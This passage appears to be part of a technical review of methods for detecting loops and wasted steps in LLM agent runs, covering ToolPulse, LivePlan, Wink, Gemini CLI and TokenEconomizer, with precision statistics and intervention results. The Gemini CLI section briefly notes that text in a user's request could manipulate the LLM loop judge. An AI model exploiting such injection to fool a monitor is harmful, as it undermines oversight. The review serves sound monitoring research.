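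The hybrid classified 98% of all runs correctly. This accuracy means little here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have been correct on about 96% of them.

### Why rare cycles make precision hard to achieve

If a share p of runs are bad cycles, and a detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the healthy runs, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

Bad cycles made up 3.6% of the runs. Similarity alone catches 91% of them but also flags 18% of healthy runs, so its precision is only 16%. If half the runs had been bad cycles, its precision would have been 84%. The hybrid flags only about 2% of healthy runs, but healthy runs are so common that these false alarms make up more than a third of its alarms. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could raise at most five false alarms in 1,518 healthy runs. In a service where one run in 200 was a bad cycle, its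 precision would drop to about 18%.

The share of bad cycles also depends on how researchers define them. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in 1,484 of 4,275 runs, about a third, of a similar stock-market assistant, also at IBM. The researchers counted a run as a cycle if it called any agent or tool more than once, so looking up two companies with the same tool would count. One of their classifiers detected anomalies, which included cycles, errors and departures from the expected path, with a precision above 99%. But its most useful inputs included the numbers of tool calls and steps, which are close to the definition of a cycle used in the study.

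### Why different price series look alike

George and colleagues attribute the similarity method's false alarms mainly to a tool that returns long lists of daily prices. The lists for two companies often had high cosine similarity even when the prices were very different. Most of the text around the prices (dates, field names, punctuation) is likely to be the same for every company, which could explain the high similarity.

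Other evidence suggests that embedding models handle numbers badly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the vector for "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. The test used single sentences rather than price lists, but the weakness appears to be the same.

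It could also cause a false alarm in trace B, where the embedding may barely change when "5 failed" becomes "3 failed". A harness can avoid this by extracting such numbers with ordinary code and comparing them directly. For the stock-market assistant, it could also compare the company symbols in the calls and use embeddings only for prose, such as news summaries.

### How far the evidence goes

The reported thresholds are the ones that gave the best results on the same 1,575 runs, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on some runs and measure precision and recall on others. The sample of bad cycles is also small, and even without tuning, 49 correct alarms out of 79 are compatible with a true precision from about 51% to 72%. The thresholds may not carry over to another embedding model either, because models differ in the cosine similarities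 they produce for unrelated texts.

The labels also limit what the study tests. The calls in a silent cycle could differ in wording, but their outputs had to be identical. A simple check for identical outputs might therefore have found these cycles without embeddings, but it was not among the four methods. The error cycles were already evident because they hit the step limit. George and colleagues give only the combined total of 57, so the share of each kind is unknown. Ten differently worded searches that returned ten different useless pages would not have met the definition of a silent cycle, and an alarm for them would have counted as false.

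In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) rebuilt the hybrid for simulated customer service at an airline and a shop, using weighted word counts in place of embeddings. The hybrid gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A score based only on the number of steps in a run did so 72% of the time. Most of the failed agents had given up too early rather than gone in circles. The part of the detector that counts repeated calls found any repetition in only 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the hybrid finds cycles, but it is a good reason not to use a repetition detector as a general test for failure.

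### Filtering searches before they run

A harness can also compare the meaning of actions before running them. *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this for ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting. If a new action's embedding is too close to an earlier action's, the harness skips the new action and adds a message to the context to steer the model's next choice.

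The test used a sample of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Filtering improved the answers' F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 10% and reduced model calls by 5–6%. But it helped only the Qwen models and made the LLaMA models worse.

One possible reason is that an agent sometimes needs several similar searches. To answer the HotpotQA question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", an agent may need one search for each plant, and the two queries might differ by a single word. A filter that skips the second search leaves the agent without search results for one of the plants. Models may also differ in how they respond to the message, and some may write another similar query.

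An earlier method, *Focused ReAct* (2024), responds more drastically to a repeated action by telling the model to give its final answer. It assumes that the agent has gathered enough information by then. Accuracy rose by 18% to 530% in relative terms on three small models, but the method also changes how the agent keeps track of the question, so stopping early may not explain the whole gain. The assumption would be wrong for trace A, where the agent still hasn't identified which file the tests load.

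### Stopping when drafts settle

In the experiment by Shrivastava with a writer and a critic, the harness compares each draft with the one before it. If e_t is the embedding of draft t, the distance between drafts is

d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}).

The loop stops when this distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row. Requiring two small distances prevents a single minor revision from ending the loop. For the question about Cypress and Ajuga, the drafts developed like this:

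| Draft | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | None | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The quality score is a language model's rating of the draft from 0 to 1. The rule stopped the loop after draft 4, while the standard version would have continued to draft 6.

Over 60 questions, the embedding rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, and the average score was only 0.004 lower, well within the noise. But on the same questions, always stopping after three drafts did better, using 53% fewer tokens than six rounds with practically the same quality. A version of the embedding rule that also stopped when the quality score no longer rose ended the loop sooner, after 2.4 rounds on average, but used 129% more tokens than the full six rounds because the model had to rate every draft.

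Neither version found the best draft. The highest-rated draft for each question scored 0.785 on average, compared with 0.670 for the sixth draft. Part of that gap is probably due to noise, since choosing the highest of six ratings favours drafts that the model happened to overrate.

A small distance between drafts can also mean either that the writer has finished or that it is stuck on a wrong answer the critic can't help it correct. Stopping saves money in both cases, but the draft is fit to use only in the first. The text can change a lot even when the distance is small. Draft 4 was almost 50% longer than draft 3, yet the distance between them was only 0.007. In a long report, a revision that adds one crucial fact might produce a distance near zero.

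### Comparing groups of steps

A loop often consists of several steps, such as an edit followed by a test, so comparing single steps may not be enough. AgentScope, a tool for diagnosing failed runs by Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, includes a rule for what they call a "step loop". For a group size k and a step t, it takes two successive groups of steps:

A_t = (n_{t−k}, …, n_{t−1}) and B_t = (n_t, …, n_{t+k−1}).

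The run contains a step loop if, for some t, B_t repeats the meaning of A_t without observable progress. The comparison covers the purpose, action, reasoning and tool result at each matching position. The decision can be based on either a similarity threshold or an LLM judge, which is a language model that assesses the two groups.

With k = 2, the rule would compare the first edit and test in trace A with the second edit and test. A judge could detect that the same test failed with the same message both times. In trace B, it could detect that failures had fallen from five to three, which a similarity threshold might miss. But the group size has to fit the loop. If an agent repeats three different steps in the same order, successive groups of two never match, so a harness would need to try several sizes.

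This check was the slowest of AgentScope's ten, taking about 85 seconds on average in a sample of 20 runs. The number of model calls grows with the square of the number of groups to compare, so it rises quickly in long runs, where loops do the most damage. Bi and colleagues don't give a separate accuracy for this check. The whole system identified the correct type of failure in 42–46% of 303 runs into which they had inserted faults.

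Language model judges do poorly at picking out individual wasted steps. In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to mark the redundant steps in 200 successful customer-service runs. The best average F1 was 25%, from a model given the three steps before and after each step. The same model scored 8% when given only the step itself.

The task was hard for people too, and annotating one run took an expert about an hour. A step counted as redundant if the agent would have succeeded without it. This included reasonable exploration, such as looking up flight FA-1002 before cancelling FA-1003. During the run, a monitor would often lack the information to identify such a lookup as unnecessary.

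## ToolPulse: finding approximate repetition in sequences of actions

An agent can keep repeating roughly the same sequence of steps without making progress, even when no two steps are identical. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) presents ToolPulse, a program that looks for such patterns while a coding agent works. It checks each tool call before the harness runs it and each result before the model reads it. When it finds a problem, it usually adds a message to the result, and the agent decides what to do next. It can also hold back a call, such as an edit to a file the agent has never opened.

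In a pilot study, the researchers compared three ways of finding repeated sequences. Two use Sequitur, an algorithm that finds repeated phrases in a string of symbols, and the third uses the matrix profile, which compares stretches of a numerical series.

### Sequitur

As Nevill-Manning and Witten explain in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, Sequitur reads one symbol at a time and builds a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a longer sequence. The grammar has to meet two conditions:

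- No pair of neighbouring symbols appears more than once.
- Every rule has at least two uses.

When a pair repeats, Sequitur replaces both copies with a new symbol. When a rule has only one use left, Sequitur deletes it and puts its contents back. Suppose an agent reads a file (R), edits it (E) and runs the tests (T), three times over. S stands for the whole run:

| Actions so far | Grammar | What Sequitur did |
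|---|---|---|
| R E T R | S → R E T R | Nothing, since no pair repeats |
| R E T R E | S → A T A, A → R E | Replaced the repeated pair R E with A |
| R E T R E T | S → B B, B → R E T | Replaced the repeated pair A T with B, then deleted A, which had only one use left |
| R E T R E T R E T | S → B B B, B → R E T | Replaced the third copy with B |

The final grammar shows the loop and how many times it occurred. The algorithm suits a live monitor because it updates the grammar after every action, and its total running time grows linearly with the length of the run.

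The simplest detector in the pilot used tool names as symbols and raised an alarm when a sequence of at least three symbols occurred at least three times. In traces A and B, the agent alternates between an editing tool and a command tool, so both runs become E T E T E T E T. Sequitur finds the pair E T four times, but the pair is too short to count. It also finds E T E T, which is long enough but occurs only twice, so the detector raises no alarm on either trace. If the alternation continued, the detector would raise an alarm after the sixth round, whether or not the number of failing tests was falling.

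### Replacing tool names with labels

A tool's name may not show what an agent is doing, because the same command tool can search files, install software and run tests. The second detector, Semantic Sequitur, first gives each step one of 13 labels based on its purpose and result, such as "edit", "re-edit file", "test run with failure" and "test run with no error". Fixed rules assign the labels, so labeling requires no second model.

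Trace A becomes an edit and a failed test, followed by three rounds of re-edit and failed test. Trace B gets the same labels except the last, which is a successful test run. The labels record whether a test run failed but not how many tests failed, so they omit the drop from five failures to three to one.

ToolPulse uses this detector to find what Yang and colleagues call a functional cycle. It raises an alarm when the run so far ends with the same sequence of labels three times in a row. They describe the sequence as having "more than one label", but their formula and settings require at least three. If two were enough, "failed test, re-edit" would have occurred three times in a row by the fourth edit in both traces, and ToolPulse would interrupt trace B just as the agent made the edit that fixes the last failure. With a minimum of three, ToolPulse raises no alarm on either trace. On a longer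 version of trace A, it would raise one only at the seventh edit, once the doubled sequence (failed test, re-edit, failed test, re-edit) had occurred three times.

### The matrix profile

Both versions of Sequitur need symbols that match exactly, but the matrix profile works with numbers, so it can find stretches that are close without being identical. *The Matrix Profile*, a guide to the STUMPY software library, defines the profile as the list of distances between each window of a series and its nearest neighbour elsewhere in the series. The calculation leaves out a window's match with itself, because that distance is always zero.

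In the series 2, 8, 3, 9, 5, 2, 8, 4, we compare only non-overlapping windows of three numbers. The distance between the first window (2, 8, 3) and the last (2, 8, 4) is √(0² + 0² + 1²) = 1.

| Window | Nearest match | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 3 | 2, 8, 4 | 1.00 |
| 8, 3, 9 | 5, 2, 8 | 3.32 |
| 3, 9, 5 | 2, 8, 4 | 1.73 |
| 9, 5, 2 | 2, 8, 3 | 7.68 |
| 5, 2, 8 | 8, 3, 9 | 3.32 |
| 2, 8, 4 | 2, 8, 3 | 1.00 |

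The last column is the matrix profile. A low value marks a stretch that recurs, and a high value marks an unusual one.

ToolPulse describes each step with 36 numbers instead of one. They cover the length of the agent's reasoning, the tool name, the arguments, the length of the observation, the running time and whether an error occurred. For two windows of w steps, x and y, the distance is

d(x, y) = √( (‖x₁ − y₁‖² + … + ‖x_w − y_w‖²) / w ).

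Dividing by w lets ToolPulse use the same threshold for windows of 3, 5 and 8 steps. It raises an alarm for "strategic fixation" when the last three consecutive windows of the same length are within 1.10 of one another. The alarm therefore depends only on recent steps, although the full matrix profile searches further back.

ToolPulse hashes the tool name and the arguments separately and gives the name more weight. Two different names usually contribute about 0.80 × √2 = 1.13 to the distance between two steps, and two different sets of arguments contribute at most 0.45 × √2 = 0.64. These contributions combine as squares, as in the formula. Because one hash covers all the arguments, changing a single flag can count as much as changing everything. The detector accepts near-duplicates because arguments carry little weight. It doesn't measure how similar the arguments are, whereas the embedding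 threshold in IBM's stock-market agent does measure similarity between outputs.

Three windows of three steps need nine steps, so traces A and B, with eight each, are too short for an alarm. Adding rounds to trace A wouldn't trigger one at first. With windows of three or five steps, one window starts with an edit and the next with a test, so the detector compares every edit with a test, and the difference in tool names is normally enough to exceed 1.10. Windows of eight steps line up edits with edits, but three of them take 24 steps, or 12 rounds. By then the detector would probably raise an alarm, provided the running times and text lengths stayed similar. It would probably also raise one on a healthy agent repairing a dozen failures one by one, because none of the 36 numbers measures how many tests fail.

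ToolPulse has three further rules. One flags three identical calls in a row, and another flags an edit to an unopened file. The third, "failure inertia", flags the same error recurring from the same tool within eight steps, with no change to the program or environment in between. Trace A has no identical calls, and an edit separates any two of its failed tests, so these rules don't catch its repetition either.

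### What the researchers learned from the pilot

The pilot ran two models on 30 Python bug-fixing tasks. On the 60 runs without help, tool names produced seven loop alarms, labels produced two, and the matrix profile produced 55. The main version of ToolPulse kept the labels and the matrix profile.

The pilot also showed how a reminder can delay a fix. In one task, the testing program `pytest` was missing. The agent without help simply installed it, but an agent that received a prompt about the error first tried to write alternative code and installed the program only after more failures. In all three cases where unaided agents made the same call twice in a row, they then stopped repeating it on their own. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for identical calls from two to three and limited error alarms to repeated failures without a recovery attempt.

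### The main experiment

The main experiment used 90 bug-fixing tasks, 30 each in Python, C++ and Java, and three models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Each model attempted each task once without help and once with each of four forms of help, which gave 90 × 3 × 5 = 1,350 trajectories. The detection settings were the same for all four forms:

- A short reminder states what the agent has done, for example that it called a tool with the same arguments three times.
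- Fixed advice adds a general suggestion, such as revising the strategy if progress is insufficient.
- A structured reminder puts the short reminder and the tool's result into JSON, a format with named fields.
- Model-written advice comes from a second, fast model, which reads the task and the previous three steps and recommends a next action.

An LLM judge, Kimi-K3, assessed the alarms for functional cycles, strategic fixation and failure inertia. It received the task, the message to the agent, up to eight steps before the alarm and up to three after it. It decided whether the alarm was valid, whether the behaviour stopped and whether the agent made a substantive correction. For example, a new hypothesis or source of evidence counted as a substantive correction of strategic fixation, but a small change to the arguments did not. The correction didn't have to succeed. For the other two rules,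 meeting the rule's condition is itself the fault, so the researchers counted all of those alarms as valid.

| Alarm | Number | Judged valid | Substantive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic fixation (matrix profile) | 1,841 | 1,134 (61.6%) | 699 (61.6% of valid alarms) |
| Functional cycle (Semantic Sequitur) | 48 | 29 (60.4%) | 19 (65.5% of valid alarms) |
| Failure inertia | 154 | 110 (71.4%) | 100 (90.9% of valid alarms) |
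| Three identical calls | 164 | By definition | 20 (12.2%) |
| Edit to an unopened file | 86 | By definition | 41 (47.7%) |

The matrix profile raised most of the alarms, and more than a third of them were wrong according to the judge. The true share may be higher, because an expert who checked 100 of the judge's assessments disagreed about validity in 13 cases and considered all 13 alarms invalid. The judge had called 12 of them valid. If the judge considered about 62 of the 100 alarms valid, as in the full set, correcting those 12 would leave about 50. The judge also received at most nine steps up to and including the alarm, while three windows of five or eight steps cover 15 or 24, so it had to assess the longer patterns from only part of the evidence.

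These figures measure precision. The researchers didn't look for loops that the detectors had missed, so recall is unknown.

### Changes of course without more repairs

After valid alarms of the three kinds that Kimi-K3 assessed, the agents made substantive corrections 61.6% to 90.9% of the time. Yet they repaired about as many bugs as agents without help:

| Help | Bugs repaired, of 270 | Gained compared with no help | Lost compared with no help |
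|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | | |
| Short reminder | 105 | 15 | 11 |
| Fixed advice | 104 | 11 | 8 |
| Structured reminder | 99 | 8 | 10 |
| Model-written advice | 103 | 13 | 11 |

Some of the corrections would probably have happened without a message. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them unaided. The median recovery took two steps in one set of tasks and three in the other, about the same as the three steps that Kimi-K3 examined after each alarm. The paper also describes a shopping agent that keeps switching between two product pages and then chooses the suitable product, with no sign that it noticed the loop.

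Yang and colleagues don't give a matching correction rate for agents without help in the main experiment, but the pilot allows a rough comparison. In the pilot, the same pattern recurred later in the run after 34 of 55 matrix-profile alarms (62%) without help and after 20 of 45 (44%) with it. This suggests that the messages have some effect, but the numbers are small and several alarms can come from one run.

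A correction may also be short-lived. If an agent returns to its old approach four steps after an alarm, the return falls outside the judge's three-step window. The rule for identical calls is stricter, because a correction doesn't count as substantive if another episode occurs at any later point in the run. This may partly explain why only 12.2% of alarms for identical calls led to a substantive correction.

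Even a lasting change may not address the cause of the failure. If an alarm in trace A led the agent to rewrite `parse_date` with a different library, the judge might reasonably classify the change as substantive, but the tests would still load the old file. An agent may also face several obstacles. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This difference is probably due in part to easier tasks, but it fits the idea that removing one obstacle is often not enough.

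Messages can also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the overall effect as

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

where p is the share of tasks that fail without help, r is the share of those that help rescues, and d is the share of successful tasks that help disrupts. For ToolPulse's short reminders, p is 169/270, r is 15/169 and d is 11/101. The rescued tasks add 5.6 percentage points and the disrupted tasks subtract 4.1, which leaves a gain of 1.5 points.

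Their experiments show that accurate alarms don't prevent this. They trained a model that was very good at predicting failure and used it to undo an agent's last action or add a warning. On one set of questions, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Helping only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points across the three models tested. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a similar cancellation of gains and losses, with guide text changing the outcome of 34 of 165 web tasks for a net gain of only six.

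Chance could explain ToolPulse's gains and losses too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, even at temperature 0, the setting in the ToolPulse experiment. ToolPulse's repair rates vary by 2.2 points across all five conditions, from 36.7% to 38.9%. The 26 outcomes that changed under short reminders split 15 to 11. If each had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 56% of the time.

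At least 297 of the 1,080 assisted runs also received no help. The number with an alarm would be 783 if no run triggered more than one of the five rules, and lower otherwise. Including the runs without alarms in the totals dilutes any effect on the others. Timing may also matter, because ToolPulse needs at least nine steps to detect a functional cycle or strategic fixation. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that how a coding agent divides its first ten steps between reading and editing strongly predicts its overall success.

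The published results can't separate most of these explanations, but they show that the choice of model mattered more than any form of help. Without help, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 38 of 90 bugs and Qwen3-Coder-Plus repaired 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had more alarms for strategic fixation than Qwen3.6-27B (3.40 against 1.82 per 100 steps), yet it repaired three more bugs without help. Avoiding repetition and finding the right repair are therefore at least partly separate abilities.

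Further analysis could narrow the explanations. Running the detectors on the 270 unaided trajectories and having the judge assess what happened next would show how many corrections needed no message. Counting gains and losses separately for runs with and without alarms would help estimate the effect of chance, since runs without alarms received no help. The strongest test would be to continue the same run from the same point many times, with and without the message. *OPRD* (2026), a study of reminders for coding agents, uses part of this design. It inserts a reminder before an action, has the model choose again, and records separately whether the agent followed the reminder and whether the final code passed the tests.

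### Why short reminders were enough

Short reminders had the highest rate of substantive corrections, but part of their lead comes from the mix of alarms. Agents with structured reminders had 68 alarms for identical calls, compared with 16 for agents with short reminders, and few of these alarms led to corrections under any form of help. Leaving them out changes the comparison:

| Help | All alarms | Without identical calls | Strategic fixation only |
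|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 67.8% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Fixed advice | 59.2% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Structured reminder | 52.6% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Model-written advice | 56.1% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The percentages count only valid alarms, including those that are valid by definition. Short reminders still do better, but alarms from the same run aren't independent, so even the gap of about ten points between the first two rows for strategic fixation is only borderline evidence.

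A likely reason is that the longer messages contained little the agent could use. For strategic fixation, the fixed advice amounts to checking whether the work has stalled and changing strategy if it has. A capable model can infer this from the reminder alone. Advice seems to help more when the remedy is specific. After an edit to an unopened file, telling the agent to inspect the file first led to a substantive correction in 11 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 for the short reminder, though these samples are very small.

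Model-written advice is specific, but the second model receives only the task, a description of the alarm and the last three steps. The agent usually has more information about what it has tried, so a confident recommendation from the second model can send it in the wrong direction. A short reminder avoids this risk by leaving the choice to the agent. Vasudev and colleagues also found that more detailed feedback can do harm. When they replaced a generic warning with an explanation written for the situation, success fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1, although it rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen3-8B. Both models did better with no warning.

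Repeated messages may lose their effect too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the design of OpenDev, reports that short reminders at the moment of decision work better than long instructions at the start, but that models start to ignore a reminder that appears every turn. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, another monitor for coding agents, which requires a minimum number of steps between pieces of model-written advice.

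In the ToolPulse experiment, there were 1,124 strategic fixation alarms under model-written advice, with streaks of up to 30 consecutive steps. The other three forms of help had 717 alarms in total, none on consecutive steps. Because the windows overlap, some consecutive alarms would be expected under every form of help. The software may therefore have suppressed or recorded repeated alarms differently across the forms, which would make the correction rate for model-written advice hard to compare with the others.

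The repair counts don't show that any form of help is better than another. A short reminder is still the sensible default because it adds almost no overhead and doesn't require a second model.

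## LivePlan, Wink, Gemini CLI and TokenEconomizer: fixed rules or a second model as judge

ToolPulse uses fixed rules to decide when to interrupt an agent. A harness could instead show the run to a second language model and ask whether the agent is stuck. Four monitors for coding agents, all in use or under test in 2026, divide this work between rules and models in different ways.

### How LivePlan reads a run

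LivePlan, which *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* presented in August 2026, detects trouble with fixed rules and uses a second model only to write advice. It keeps two records of the run. The first is a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions. Each distinct action is a point, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. If an agent opens file X, then file Y, then X again, the last arrow leads back to the point for opening X.

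The second record is a string with one symbol per step for the phase of work: navigation (looking for the fault), reproduction (confirming it), patching or validation. A run of three searches, one reproduction, one edit and one test becomes N N N R P V. LivePlan then looks for four kinds of pattern:

| Pattern | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow back to an earlier action | Opening the same file again | Runs the action and adds advice |
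| Repeated cycles of actions or thoughts | Running one failing command over and over | Refuses the action and adds advice |
| More than seven steps in a row in one phase | Eight searches without an edit | Runs the action and adds advice |
| A missing phase | Submitting a patch without testing it | Refuses the action and adds advice |

LivePlan applies its rules after the agent proposes an action and before the harness runs it. It refuses at most five actions in a row, so a mistaken rule can't block the agent forever. When a rule fires, the second model receives the software issue, the steps since the last alarm, the latest advice and a fixed message about the pattern, and recommends a next step. If the second model gave advice fewer than five steps ago, the agent gets only the fixed message.

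The researchers chose the seven-step limit from runs without help. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. Because these averages are close, the limit probably flags many runs that would succeed, which is one reason LivePlan doesn't refuse actions under this rule. A long search can be wasteful, but a repair that affects several files can require one.

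### Timing and the strength of the adviser

The main test used the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long repair tasks from real software projects. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V3 did the repairs and a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, gave the advice. The middle columns count issues whose outcome differed from the run without help.

| Help | Issues solved | Newly solved | No longer solved | Cost per issue |
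|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.76% | | | $0.05 |
| Fixed advice when a rule fires | 25.00% | 25 | 16 | $0.11 |
| Second model checks every five steps | 28.79% | 35 | 16 | $0.12 |
| LivePlan | 34.09% | 33 | 2 | $0.15 |

The periodic checks and LivePlan rescued almost the same number of issues. LivePlan did better because it turned far fewer of the agent's earlier successes into failures, the kind of harm Vasudev and colleagues measured.

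One run shows how a fixed schedule can cause such harm. At step 10, the agent opened the exact location of the bug. The periodic adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and recommended more exploration, which took up the next five steps. At step 15, the adviser suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to finish and submitted its work without solving the issue. An adviser triggered only by signs of trouble might have left the agent alone at step 10.

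However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Removing the rules also removes the message identifying which pattern the adviser should address, and the means of deciding which actions to refuse. A cleaner test would call the adviser at randomly chosen steps, as many times as LivePlan does, with the same information and powers.

Chance also explains part of the gap. The researchers repeated the runs without help and kept only the 222 issues that had the same outcome both times. Success rates on these issues were 19.82% without help, 20.27% with fixed advice, 23.87% with periodic checks and 27.03% with LivePlan. LivePlan's lead over periodic checks shrank from about 14 issues to 7, and fixed advice solved only one more issue than no help.

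The rise from 21.76% to 34.09% also doesn't measure how well the rules detect stuck runs, because the adviser can contribute to the repair itself. In one run with a different pair of models, the adviser listed all five key elements of the reference solution. An agent that receives such a message may solve the issue whether or not it was stuck. Even the periodic version, which intervenes on a schedule, raised the success rate by seven percentage points. The researchers call a stronger adviser a prerequisite for useful intervention. That is reasonable for a repair system, but it means the success rate depends on the quality of both the alarms and the advice.

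LivePlan raised an alarm and called the adviser in 93.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 83.3% with MiniMax-M2.5. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 52.5% of the issues unaided, but only 16.7% of its runs with LivePlan had no call. Even if all of those would have succeeded without advice, at least 43% of the runs with a call (35.8% of all runs) probably would have as well. Those alarms weren't necessarily wrong, since an agent can waste steps and still succeed. The alarms' precision is unknown because the researchers didn't have people label them.

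### Wink: periodic judgment in production

Wink monitors a coding agent that thousands of developers at Meta use inside their editor. At fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment), Wink sends the run so far to a language model, which checks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, repeatedly failing to use a tool, and getting stuck in a loop. The agent keeps working during the check, and Wink adds any guidance to the agent's history once it is ready.

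The definition of a loop includes making "the same or similar tool calls" three or more times in a row, repeatedly editing one file, and reasoning at length without making progress. A fixed rule would need a precise measure of "similar". A language model can judge similarity without one, but two models, or the same model on two occasions, may judge it differently.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. The models flagged 29.2% of the runs for some misbehaviour and 5.2% for loops. In a comparison of two agent models, loops occurred in 2.18% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% with Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus followed instructions better. *Wink* required at least 80% precision from its classifiers but doesn't report their recall, so the true share of loops could be higher or lower.

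The Wink paper then studied 10,554 runs in which the system had intervened. An LLM judge read the 15 steps after the intervention and counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress.

| Runs | All misbehaviour | Loops and other reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| One intervention | 90.93% recovered | 94.29% recovered |
| Several interventions | 79.07% recovered | 73.78% recovered |
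| Both groups combined | 84.9% recovered | 79.6% recovered |

The first row makes the results look better than they are. Agents that recover at once rarely need a second intervention, so sorting runs by the number of interventions puts many of the easy recoveries in the first group. In a manual check of tens of the judge's "recovered" verdicts, 85.71% were correct.

More importantly, these rates have no comparison group, and Duan and colleagues found that many agents recover from errors without help. A separate experiment included a comparison group by having Wink detect misbehaviour but give no guidance on a random part of the traffic. Its checks flagged misbehaviour 18.61% of the time there, and 15.14% of the time where it also gave guidance. This reduction of about a fifth is a better estimate of the benefit than the 90% recovery rate, although it uses the same kind of model judgment to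 count misbehaviour.

In a 15-day trial with half of the traffic in each group, Wink also had modest benefits, reducing tokens per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%. Nanda and colleagues don't report whether the finished code was correct more often. In a sample of runs that didn't recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the guidance (37%).

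### Gemini CLI: correcting a judge that interrupted batch work

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, first looks for loops with an exact-match check, which takes little compute. The check flags a loop after five identical calls in a row, according to a comment in *loop guard.rs*, a file from another coding agent that copies the setting. To find loops that this check misses, a language model acting as judge periodically reads the agent's recent turns.

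In early 2026, this judge was mistaking legitimate batch work for loops, for example when an agent added a header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, a change to Google's own code repository, identified four causes:

- The judge did not receive the user's request, so it couldn't tell whether the user had asked for repetition.
- The prompt used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times", and its exception for gradual progress covered only edits to a single file.
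- The prompt did not tell the judge to compare arguments, so the same tool applied to ten files looked like one repeated action.
- The checks started early and recurred often.

The new version gives the judge the original request and instructions to compare file paths, line numbers and content. It explicitly exempts batch work across files, repeated builds and debugging that is making progress. The categories of repetition now require identical outcomes. Google's automated code reviewer flagged the risk that text in the user's request could manipulate the judge, so the final version uses tags to separate the request from the instructions.

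The first check now comes after 40 turns instead of 30. The default interval between checks rose from 3 turns to 10, and the minimum interval from 5 to 7. Fewer checks make a false alarm less likely. If each check of a healthy run had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-turn run would fall from 21% with the old defaults (24 checks) to 7% with the new ones (seven checks). But an agent that gets stuck at turn 5 can now continue for 35 turns before the judge first examines the run.

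These changes address plausible causes, but their tests check only that the software works as intended, for instance that the request reaches the judge, and don't measure how often the judge is right. Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog* notes that when Gemini CLI detects a loop, it also lets the user turn off detection for the session. This limits the harm from false alarms, but only if someone is there to respond.

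### TokenEconomizer: a rule raises the alarm and a judge can dismiss it

TokenEconomizer (October 2026) tries to reduce the cost of commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. One of its three parts is a guard against failure loops. A rule flags a possible loop, and a model then decides whether to act on it, whereas in LivePlan a rule decides and a model advises.

The rule checks for repeated "failure signatures", frequent errors and runs that exceed a turn budget. A signature is the first error line of a failing result, with numbers, memory addresses and file paths removed. The turn budget is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of the lengths of earlier successful runs in the same project. If that percentile is 24 turns, the budget is 30.

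Repeated signatures alone are a poor guide to failure. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs, of which 10 failed. A signature recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the 50 successful ones. An alarm at the first repeat would therefore have caught nine of the ten failures, but only 20% of the runs it flagged would have been failures, compared with about 17% of runs picked at random.

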